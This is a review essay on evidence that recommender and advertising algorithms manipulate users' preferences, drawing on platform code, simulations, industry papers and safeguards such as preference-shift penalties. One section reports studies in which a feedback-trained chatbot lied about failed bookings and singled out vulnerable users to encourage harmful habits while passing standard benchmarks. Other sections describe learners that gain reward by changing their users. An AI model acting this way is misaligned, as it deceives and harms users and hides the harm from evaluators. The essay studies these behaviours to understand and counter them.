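# Manipulation by recommender systems and advertising algorithms: the evidence on democracy and mental health

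## How advertising-funded feeds work and what counts as manipulation

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X all use one, and their revenue comes largely from advertising, which gives them a commercial reason to keep people on the app. Their systems learn from engagement, meaning measured user activity such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. For more than a decade, critics have argued that software that learns what holds attention will also learn to change what people want, believe and feel, and that this harms democracy and mental health.

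Whether the critics are right depends partly on how these systems work and partly on what "manipulation" means. The mechanics are the easier half.

### From a few thousand posts to one screen

X is a convenient example because it is the only major network to have published the code behind its feed. According to X's documentation (2026), when someone opens the default "For You" feed in the app, the system loads their recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It gathers recent posts from those accounts, along with posts from other accounts that a similarity search matches to the user's past behaviour. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, blocked authors and anything the user has already seen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that traces the code with the help of AI, reports that ranking narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, of which 35 reach the screen. The extra 15 allow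 for posts that final visibility checks remove.

To rank the candidate posts, a model first estimates how likely the user is to like each one, reply to it, repost it, linger on it or follow its author, and how likely they are to mute, block or report. X's documentation lists fifteen such responses, and the fuller code X released in August 2026 has about sixty.

Most recommender systems base their estimates on how similar users engaged with similar posts, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. He estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of over half a million videos. Yet the predictions for any single post are poor. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over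 5%. These rates are hard to reconcile with the popular belief that the systems know users better than they know themselves, though Narayanan thinks the systems are accurate in the aggregate and most powerful at that level.

The system then has to turn many predictions into one order. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each response)

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation study of X, uses the same sum with replies, retweets, likes and quotes. Two of these responses are enough to show how the sum behaves.

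| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score, both weights 1 | Score, comments weighted 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 5% | 3% | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Post A ranks first when the weights are equal, but post B ranks first when comments are weighted 10. The company changed only the weight on comments between the two columns; the posts and the user are the same. Facebook made this kind of change in 2018, when it gave more weight to comments and reshares.

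X released its ranking weights in August 2026, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Social Media Today listed the main ones: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link and −234 for a report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action. Social Media Today makes the common mistake of treating the weights as points that a post earns or loses each time somebody acts. If the model gives a viewer a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 in that viewer's ranking, which is enough to cancel a 47% chance of a like. The weight for reports has to be large because reports are so rare that a small one would have no noticeable effect.

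The weights also change over time. Mick, who tracks each release of the code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" tap grew from 43.2 in August to 55.72 by December, while the weight on a like rose to 0.708. Narayanan had also noted frequent changes in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, a Knight First Amendment Institute piece about the company's first code release in 2023. Any study of the algorithm therefore covers only the versions in use at the time.

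X also adjusts the sum. It multiplies the score of a second post from the same author by 0.625, and the score of a post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. So even a feed built on engagement does not purely maximise engagement.

### How the advertisements get in

Advertisers compete for the remaining slots by auction. Meta runs one whenever someone opens Facebook or Instagram, billions of times a day according to The Keyword's *Meta uses automated auctions to deliver ads on Facebook and Instagram*. The advertiser sets a budget, a bid and a goal such as a click or a sale, as Meta's *Bidding* explains to developers. The bid alone doesn't settle the matter. Graphed's *What is Facebook Ad Bidding?*, a marketing firm's guide, gives the rule roughly as:

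total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

Like the earlier predictions, the estimated action rate is a probability, in this case the chance that this person will do what the advertiser is paying for. Suppose a shoe shop bids $10 for a sale and Meta estimates a 1% chance of one. The bid is worth 10 cents. If a rival bids $4 and has a 4% chance of a sale, its bid is worth 16 cents, so it wins if the two advertisements are of equal quality. Google's auction for advertisements on other websites also ranks them on more than the bid. Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* lists the ranking factors as bids, campaign goals and a quality score.

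An auction like this gives a discount to any advertisement that provokes a response, for any reason. Narayanan's example is advertisements featuring earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anyone clicks on any advertisement, so the system records a success if one viewer in a thousand clicks on a revolting picture out of morbid curiosity. It doesn't record how many people recoiled. The system finds that disgust gets clicks by looking for patterns in behaviour, without a psychologist designing it to do so. Narayanan stresses that little human knowledge about what hooks people goes into these systems.

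The longer people use a feed, the more advertising revenue it earns. If a person scrolls for 30 minutes a day, sees one advertisement a minute, and advertisers pay a cent per view, that person brings in 30 cents a day, and ten more minutes would bring in another 10 cents. Longer visits also give the system more behaviour to learn from, which improves its predictions. No one can measure how much a single post adds to a year's advertising income, so the ranking system optimises for engagement as a proxy. Most of the problems are supposed to arise when what engages users differs from what they would choose on reflection.

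### The next click and the long run

X's published formula scores a post by the viewer's likely responses to that post. Computer scientists call a system myopic if it counts only the next response. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total reward over time. The system's horizon is how far ahead it counts.

Suppose a feed can show one of two headlines. The clickbait headline has a 12% chance of a click, but it annoys the reader, whose chance of clicking on each of the next nine posts is then only 8%. The honest headline has a 10% chance of a click, as does each of the nine posts after it. A myopic system, which considers only the current post, picks the clickbait. A system that maximizes clicks over all ten posts picks the honest headline, because it leads to an expected 1.0 clicks, compared with 0.84 for the clickbait.

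This is a real attraction of long horizons, and Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that it was one of the original reasons for platforms' interest in them. They find the switch ironic because a system that takes account of how today's post changes tomorrow's reader can also gain from changing the reader. A slow change over hundreds of posts is also harder to spot than a bad headline. They add that a company can get the same result without reinforcement learning if its engineers repeatedly retrain and retune a myopic system and keep whichever version earns the most over the following months, because the engineers are then selecting for long-term effects that the system itself ignores.

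### Four tests for manipulation

Philosophers have never agreed on what counts as manipulation between people, and the definition of manipulation by machines is also contested. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the existing definitions and found four recurring elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram, there must be a path from the system's action, through the person's beliefs or habits, to the reward. This is the easiest test to apply from outside, because it depends on the training set-up and not on what the finished system does. It also proves the least, because a system with too little data or training may never find the strategy that would raise its reward.

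Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a sense that doesn't require consciousness. A system has intent if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One proposal they review counts an action as intended if the system had alternatives and none was better according to its own model of the world. Another is to change the effect of the system's actions and see whether it adapts to keep its influence. Both are hard to try on a commercial feed, because its model of the world, if it has one, is contained in millions of numbers that outsiders can't inspect. The problem also matters for law. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a ban on manipulative techniques that would apply only to those used "purposefully".

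Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where people know about the influence and agree to it, and from coercion, where they know but don't agree. It is hard to decide how much covertness counts as manipulation, because almost nobody understands how a ranking model works, so in one sense everything a feed does is covert. Awareness isn't always protection either, since many people who know that autoplay exists to keep them watching still watch late into the night. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts covertness as a fair proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it will sometimes backfire.

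Harm means that the person would have been better off without the influence, so judging it requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues list several possible baselines, including random posts, newest-first posts, a competitor's system and no platform at all. An experiment that swaps an algorithmic feed for a chronological one (posts from followed accounts, newest first) uses a different baseline from one that pays people to quit, so their results can differ and both be correct.

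The tests for manipulation can give conflicting results. A reinforcement learning system that orders a student's maths exercises to improve results has an incentive to change what the student believes. It does so systematically, and the student probably can't see how. Some researchers would class all intentional influence of this kind as manipulation, but the student asked for the help, benefits from it, and can't learn without their beliefs changing. A recommender trying out posts at random might once show someone a post that covertly harms them and happens to raise its reward. This meets the tests of incentive, covertness and harm, but not intent, because the system chose the post by chance and may never repeat the act.

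In the example closest to the real dispute, a video site queues a long series, and a viewer finishes it mainly because they have already watched three hours. The site's system had an incentive to cause this, but we don't know whether it planned to. It is arguable whether the viewer noticed, and whether this harmed them depends on what they could otherwise have done that evening.

More recent work has shifted towards the person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or degrades the target's capacity to reason, and contrasts it with rational persuasion. The word "deliberately" again makes the definition depend on intent, which nobody can yet measure in a feed. For recommender systems, a more usable definition is influence that a system is rewarded for and that bypasses the person's informed judgement.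 This definition does not require intent. It also does not require harm, so whether manipulation causes harm has to be shown separately.

### Three versions of the charge

Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, gave the worry its first popular name in *The Filter Bubble* (2011). He had noticed that posts from his conservative friends were vanishing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on posts from liberal friends. A filter bubble forms when algorithmic selection narrows what a person sees. People often confuse it with an echo chamber, which is a social network, online or in a village pub, where people meet mostly views like their own. Turning off the algorithm would therefore end a filter bubble but not necessarily an echo chamber. Pariser's complaint applies whenever some things stop reaching people, even if their preferences stay the same.

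Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard Business School argues in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that technology companies sell predictions of human behaviour. She says they discovered that the surest way to make a prediction come true is to steer the behaviour, and that they do this deliberately.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an algorithm can manipulate users without anyone having designed it to. In his account, an algorithm rewarded for clicks can do better by making its users more predictable, and people with extreme views may be easier to predict. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which Russell later wrote with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, compares how the same group of users would change under a fixed recommender, a myopic one and one trained by reinforcement learning. The danger,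 which they call a preference shift, is that what the system shows a user changes what the user wants.

Russell's version is the hardest to check by reading code. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, observes that an earlier release referred explicitly to Elon Musk's posts and to Republicans and Democrats, while the newer code has no such references. The institute argues that if the ranking favours insults and outrage, it is because the model learned from users' reactions that such posts get attention.

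### Incentive, conduct and harm

People who argue about manipulation by algorithms are often answering different questions. Some are asking whether the algorithms have an incentive to manipulate, others whether the systems companies actually run do so, and others whether people are worse off. Answering yes to one question doesn't settle the others. An algorithm can have an incentive to manipulate without doing so. It can also manipulate someone into staying five minutes longer without doing them any significant harm. And people can be harmed without being manipulated. For example, a strictly chronological feed of friends' holiday photographs might make a lonely person miserable.

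Incentives, conduct and harm require different kinds of evidence. Mathematics and simulation provide evidence about incentives, while audits, company documents and published code provide evidence about conduct. Establishing harm requires comparing people who had the feed with people who didn't, ideally assigned at random. A trial that finds people feel better after leaving Facebook measures the effect of leaving Facebook as a whole, including contact with friends, exposure to news and lost sleep. It does not isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, let alone show that the algorithm manipulated anyone.

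Trials of this kind usually report their results in standard deviations (SD), which express the size of an effect relative to how much people ordinarily differ. On a measure that follows a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. An effect of 0.5 SD would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, 0.2 SD to the 58th, and 0.03 SD to the 51st.

That last figure comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a trial that altered people's feeds for up to six months around the 2024 US election and reduced affective polarization by about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization is the gap between warmth towards one's own party and warmth towards the opposing one. Researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100, so someone who gives their own party 80 and the other 20 has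 a gap of 60. In the trial the gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That is a very small change for one person, but the gap in America has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the trial reversed roughly two and a half years of that increase.

An average shift of 0.03 SD could also mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that three people in a hundred moved a full SD and the rest didn't move. The difference matters especially for mental health. Null results need care too, because a trial whose margin of error runs from −0.05 to +0.05 SD rules out a large effect but not one the size of Stray's.

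## Theory and simulation: why a learning system can gain by changing its users

Researchers can calculate whether a feed has an incentive to change its users if they make some assumptions about how people respond to what they see. They usually use a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It consists of a state (the situation at a given moment), the available actions, the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, and a reward. For a feed, the actions are the items it could show, and the reward is usually a click or some other engagement. If the state includes the user's preferences, and recommendations can alter them, then a system that maximises its total reward is selecting future preferences as well as posts.

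### Ten sessions with one reader

Suppose a news app shows a new reader one item in each of ten sessions. The reader clicks on dry news with probability 0.5 and on sensational news with probability 0.4. But seeing a single sensational item makes them like sensational news more, and from then on they click on it with probability 0.8.

A myopic system compares only the average clicks in the current session, 0.5 for dry news and 0.4 for sensational news, so it shows dry news every time and averages 5 clicks over the ten sessions. A planning system shows sensational news from the start. It averages 0.1 fewer clicks in the first session but 0.4 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.6 clicks in all. Planning over two sessions is enough to favor sensational news, because two sensational items average 1.2 clicks in total, compared with 1.0 for two dry ones.

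If the 0.4 were 0.55 instead, sensational news would be the better choice for the next click, so the myopic system would show it too, and the reader's taste would move to 0.8 as before. A short horizon stops a system from giving up clicks now to change the reader, but it doesn't prevent the change when the content that causes it is also the best choice for the next click.

The myopic system may well reach the same result even with the original 0.4. Learning systems usually show some items at random to find out what people like. One random sensational item moves the reader to 0.8, and a myopic system that keeps updating its estimates will then show little else.

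None of this shows that the reader is worse off, since some people enjoy sensational news. The result also depends heavily on how readers react. If three in ten quit the app after each sensational item, the planner would never show one.

### When a change counts as tampering

A real feed can't observe preferences directly. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A realistic model therefore needs a hidden variable for the user's interests. Earlier recommendations can affect this variable, and it affects later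 clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system could raise its reward by influencing those hidden interests. They say a system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

In the ten-session example, the planner shows the 0.4 reader sensational news, but it would have shown dry news if that reader's tastes could not change, so it is tampering under this definition. Showing sensational news to the 0.55 reader is not tampering, because the planner would have done so whether or not tastes could change. Yet both readers end up with the same new taste, so a system can pass a test of incentives and still change people as much as one that fails.

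Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a news feed to test whether an ordinary algorithm would find a tampering strategy by itself. The simulation had five users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The strong left-winger, for example, began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. Whenever the feed showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rose on average, up to a ceiling of 75%. This rule is a crude version of a research finding that exposure to opposing views made people more polarized. The feed used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Each episode lasted 30 recommendations.

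The system learned a strategy with distinct stages. For about the first quarter of an episode, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's political leaning. It then showed left-wingers mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked far more often. Right-wingers got the reverse. The simulation gave the feed no way to move the centrist, who mostly got centrist articles. The strategy carried over to four users not used in training.

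Such a detour can in principle increase clicks considerably. A strong left-winger whose tastes never change yields 12 clicks from 30 left-wing articles. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring that person to the ceiling, the total would be about 17. But Kasirzadeh and Evans found that a much cruder policy, which recommends at random for the first ten rounds and then sticks with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. They see this as a further reason for concern, because training kept converging on the manipulative policy even though a comparable alternative existed. The result could also mean that a company would lose little by ruling out the manipulation, but the comparison can't settle this, because random recommendations polarize some users by accident and the crude policy benefits from that too.

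### Selection can do the planning

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, found that a system made of myopic parts can still behave as if it planned. A feed might therefore behave this way even if the company that runs it could correctly say that it doesn't plan ahead. What companies have published about their training methods is evidence on whether such a claim is true.

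Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the data it will later receive. A recommender can cause this shift by changing what its users click on. It can also drive away people whose clicks are hard to predict, leaving an audience that is easier to predict. The shift isn't always bad. For example, a collision warning that works changes its own data by preventing crashes. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive can be present in the environment but hidden from the learner, because the training method gives the learner no way to respond to it. Myopic training is one way to hide an incentive, and they wanted to know how reliably it does so.

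One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a point in the next round. A properly myopic learner always defects and so loses half a point per round, even though it would break even by always cooperating. Cooperation is the warning sign because it means that the learner is giving up immediate reward for later reward.

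Ordinary myopic learners passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner was still myopic, but those that happened to cooperate had better scores at selection, and in large populations cooperation often became dominant. Engineers do much the same by hand when they retune a myopic feed for long-term earnings.

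One learner, which used Q-learning set to ignore future rewards entirely, failed without any selection. In three runs out of five it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. This happened because a learner that seldom changes its behaviour mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, so it credits the current move with a reward that the previous move earned.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site where users become more interested in any topic the system puts at the top and return more often if they like what they see. With population-based training, the recommenders predicted clicks more accurately and learned faster, but they also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user. The additional shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so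 tests on a weak system could miss a problem that a better one would have. The site's rules made some shift inevitable, but selection during population-based training made it larger.

### Understanding users or exploiting them

When a new algorithm gets more clicks, it may have learned what people like, or it may have learned how to make them click on things they don't much like. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, tried to separate the two. They show a simulated user every item alone and record the chance of a click on each, which gives a set of initial preferences that neighbouring items and past recommendations haven't influenced. Then they let a recommender arrange the items in lists. If the click rate rises while the share of clicks on the user's initial favourites falls, they count the difference as manipulation:

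manipulation score = exp[ (F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F) + (C − C₀)/(C + C₀) ]

Here C is the click rate and F is the favourites' share of clicks. C₀ and F₀ are their values when the list follows the user's initial preferences. A negative term counts as zero, so the score runs from 1, for no manipulation, to about 7.4.

A recommender can get a high score by using a decoy. Suppose a travel site offers a slow, cheap trip and a fast, expensive one, and the fast one is slightly better overall. If the site adds a third trip that is slower and more expensive than the cheap one, the cheap one looks like a bargain. When the training data contained lists like this, an algorithm that scores a whole list learned to use decoys more readily than one that scores each item separately.

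In a more realistic test, Zhu and colleagues used a simulated user that had learned to imitate clicks in records of real web searches. Half of the training data came from lists in order of initial preference, and half from lists arranged to get as many clicks as possible.

| How the list was ordered | Clicks per 100 items shown | Share of clicks on initial favourites |
|---|---|---|
| By initial preference | 19.6 | 84% |
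| By DeepFM, which scores items separately | 20.1 | 75% |
| By SetRank, which scores the whole list | 20.3 | 73% |
| For the most clicks possible | 23.2 | 55% |

The last row shows the potential gain from ordering the list purely for clicks. Clicks rose 18%, but clicks on favourites fell from roughly 16 to 13 per 100 items. The trained algorithms gained only 3–4% in clicks over the preference order and also lost clicks on favourites.

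Some of that loss may be error. A third algorithm, LambdaFM, got fewer clicks than SetRank, and a smaller share of them were on favourites, which looks more like poor prediction of people's preferences than exploitation. It still got the higher manipulation score, so the score is best read as an upper limit on the amount of exploitation.

The effect of the training data is harder to explain away. As more of the data came from the click-maximising lists, every algorithm got more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks went to favourites. Commercial feeds train on records of what earlier versions showed, so a tactic that one version learns by chance can pass to the next. In separate tests over many sessions, Zhu and colleagues found that algorithms that used a user's recent behaviour caused larger changes in preference than those that did not.

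### Chatbots that learned whom to target

A chatbot trained on its users' approval has a similar incentive, and its behaviour is easier to inspect because it is in plain words. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users and gave the ratings. After each round of training, the new version had new conversations and received new ratings.

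The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost every setting. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because the simulated users rewarded encouragement. When a flight booking failed, it told the customer it had gone through. It also told users less about the drawbacks when they asked whether to try something risky. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

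The most relevant result for feeds came from therapy-style conversations in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. It could do this even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. The model scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training, so averages alone would not have revealed the change.

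Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk customers out of travelling instead.

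None of this required training over long horizons. The therapy conversations lasted a single turn, so the model learned to target people from immediate ratings. Training over up to ten turns didn't noticeably increase the harm compared with one or two. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective.

No real person took part, and the simulated users rewarded bad advice because their instructions led them to. Williams and colleagues reply that most people don't have to behave this way, because if even one user in fifty does, a system can learn to find that user during training. This is a good reply about the incentive, but it doesn't establish how many such users exist or how easily a commercial system could identify them.

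### Penalties and blocked paths

One remedy is to make the system pay for the changes it causes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues propose that a company should use past records to learn how preferences evolve, simulate the effect of a new recommender before release, and penalise it for moving people outside a "trust region" of changes that seem safe. They offer two rough standards for safety. One is the user's original preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed under a feed that picks items at random, which they call natural preference shifts. Their training objective gives equal weight to three terms:

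objective = engagement + value by original preferences + value by random-feed preferences

The test used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle, all starting near 130 degrees. Users at two other points on the circle chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. Users also drifted towards preferences they expected the feed to satisfy, an idea taken from economic theory.

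| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning without penalties moved users into one region of the circle. It produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' initial preferences. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less strongly. With penalties, reinforcement learning left users much closer to where they would otherwise have been.

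The penalty reduced engagement by 30%, which put the penalised system below even the myopic one. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company funded by advertising would probably object. The method didn't need perfect knowledge of the users. A system trained only on a learned model of them did almost as well, with a total of 15.5 across the three measures against 16.1.

A different approach is to remove the system's incentive to change users' preferences. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats preferences as a "delicate" part of the state, because it is hard to specify which preferences are good and easy to do damage by deliberately targeting them. The method scores each action by its effect on the reward through every causal path except those that run through the delicate part. The designer does this by calculating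 the reward as if preferences had followed some default course, whatever the system actually did to them.

In the ten-session example, the designer could hold the reader's tastes at their starting values. Sensational news is then worth 0.4 in every session, and the planner gains nothing by showing it. Such a system can still respond to changes it didn't aim for. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an agent that could reach an ice cream sooner by pushing someone into a river. With the path-specific objective, the agent doesn't push the person, but it takes the short cut if the person has already fallen in.

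On the toy news site from Krueger and colleagues, the method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. It didn't stop the drift, and even a feed that chose topics at random caused some. The 0.55 reader would still change too, because sensational news beats dry news by 0.55 to 0.5 even when the calculation holds tastes at their starting values.

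Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning unlikely to change for the worse unless something aims to change them. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But they also raise the case of someone for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising, whose beliefs a system could change without aiming to.

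Krueger and colleagues had proposed a simpler fix called context swapping. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none stays long enough to benefit from the changes it makes. Context swapping largely worked in the prisoner's dilemma but failed on the news site. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, swapping slowed the drift at first but had increased it by the end. Swapping made the recommender more accurate, and an accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often.

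### Changed compared with what?

All the penalties and the path-specific objective need a baseline for how preferences would legitimately have developed. The example of the ten-session reader shows how much the scores depend on which baseline is chosen. With the original numbers, the two possible feeds score as follows.

| Feed | Clicks | Value by original preferences | Value by random-feed preferences |
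|---|---|---|---|
| All dry | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| All sensational | 7.6 | 4.0 | 7.2 |

The sensational feed is worse by the reader's original preferences but much better by the random-feed standard, because a random feed shows sensational news half the time and so converts nearly every reader within a few sessions. The three columns add up to 18.8 for sensational news and 15 for dry news, so a planner with equally weighted penalties would still convert the reader. If the penalty based on original preferences were the only one, it would need more than 2.6 times the weight of clicks to prevent this.

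Holding people to their original preferences can serve them badly. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics independently and gets poor service from a system that relies on an outdated model of them. Carroll and colleagues also don't want a feed that tries to keep people as they are. Their ideal baseline is how someone's preferences would evolve if they could see and absorb all the available content without a feed filtering it. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues use the random feed as a substitute.

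*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) generalizes the problem by replacing the single reward function of an ordinary decision process with a family of them, one for each set of preferences a person might come to have. The same recommendation can then be good by one function and bad by another, and nothing in the mathematics determines which version of the person should decide. The paper argues that existing AI alignment methods may reward questionable influence when preferences can change.

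A more recent proposal, the "bounded influence" rule in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), caps how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total, without judging the direction of the shift. This would catch a feed that changes people quickly, whether or not the change was planned. But the rule measures the shift against a reference feed, and *Constructive Alignment* notes that the right reference depends on a person's culture and development. With a random feed as the reference, the ten-session reader would exceed a tight cap in the second session and be almost back under it by the fifth, because by then the random feed would have changed them too.

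### What a simulated user can establish

A simulated user is a set of assumptions about people, and researchers usually put in the one that lets a system gain by manipulating users. On the toy news site, for example, users always become more interested in what they see. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a set-up in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentives. Such studies can't be evidence that real people change in these ways.

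Simulations can show what ordinary training methods do if people behave as the model assumes. Few would have guessed that Q-learning set to ignore future rewards would still give up immediate reward for future reward, or that a chatbot could single out 2% of its users. Simulations are also good at exposing weak safeguards. If a fix fails on a toy news site with a handful of user types, there is little reason to trust it on a platform with a billion people.

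The conclusions can reverse when the simulated people are less passive. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Someone who always clicks on what the system recommends ends up at a weighted average of their original opinion and the recommended one. If the original opinion has a weight of 0.4, a person who starts at −1 and keeps seeing articles at +1 finishes at +0.2, on the other side of the issue. Someone who gradually cuts down their use drifts back to −1. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends the idea to social networks in which people sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their preferences. A planner trained on people who always click would overestimate what it could gain from people who resist.

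Whether a system gains by changing its users depends on the size of the change as well as its direction. In the ten-session example, the system gains by converting the reader only if the reader's new taste for sensational news exceeds about 0.51. Below that, it would leave the reader alone. Simulations can't show which side of such a threshold real people fall on, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

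Training the simulated users on real records, as Zhu and colleagues did, makes their clicks more lifelike, but it doesn't reveal why people clicked, which is the problem that Alice and Bob pose. If a reader's records show a move from dry news to sensational news, the feed may have caused it, or an election that month may have. To tell which, researchers have to change the feed for some people and not others, as experiments on real platforms have done.

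## What companies have published about reinforcement learning in feeds and advertising

Companies train reinforcement learning systems on real users, and their engineers have described how. Most of the detailed papers come from YouTube, Facebook and Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. These papers are good evidence of what a system was rewarded for at the time, but weaker evidence of what runs today. Companies also have little reason to publish failed tests, and those that publish nothing may be using the same methods.

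### Looking beyond the next click

YouTube has described two reinforcement learning systems. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that proposes videos for the homepage and for the panel beside each video. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of a method called SlateQ to rank the homepage. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains how Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a system trained at Kuaishou to bring people back to the app sooner.

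| | Action | Reward | Horizon | Gain in live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, YouTube | Propose videos, out of millions | User activity such as clicks and viewing time | 4–10 hours | Viewing time +0.85%, from one refinement |
| Ie and colleagues, YouTube | Choose and order the homepage videos | Engagement now and on later visits | A set number of days, undisclosed | Longer sessions, size not stated |
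| Gauci and colleagues, Facebook | Send or drop a notification | Activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification | Long-term, length not stated | "Significant" rise in activity, size not stated |
| Cai and colleagues, Kuaishou | Set eight ranking weights | A short gap before the next visit, plus viewing time and interactions | Many visits | App openings +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |

The 0.85% in the first row is the gain of one reinforcement learning model over another, not the gain from using reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues gave both models the same reward, and the better one accounted for YouTube showing many videos at once. Both models only proposed videos, which a separate model then ranked.

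Much of their paper deals with a problem that arises when a company trains a new system on records of what an old one showed. In their example, ten videos are worth 1 to 10 points, and the old system showed the worst ones most often. Without a correction, the new model would choose the best video less than 5% of the time, because training weights each video's value by how often the old system showed it. The correction removes that weighting, and the model learns to choose the best video every time.

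SlateQ offers a cleaner comparison between long and short horizons. Ie and colleagues kept the design and inputs of YouTube's existing model and replaced its estimate of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term value:

value of a video = engagement now + expected value of what the person watches on the next visit

The value of the next visit includes the value of later visits, discounted for delay. Suppose video A keeps someone watching for 10 minutes and leads to 5 more on later visits, while video B keeps them watching for 8 minutes and leads to 9 more. The myopic model ranks A higher, but SlateQ ranks B higher because its total is 17 minutes to A's 15. In a three-week test, people who got the SlateQ version had longer sessions.

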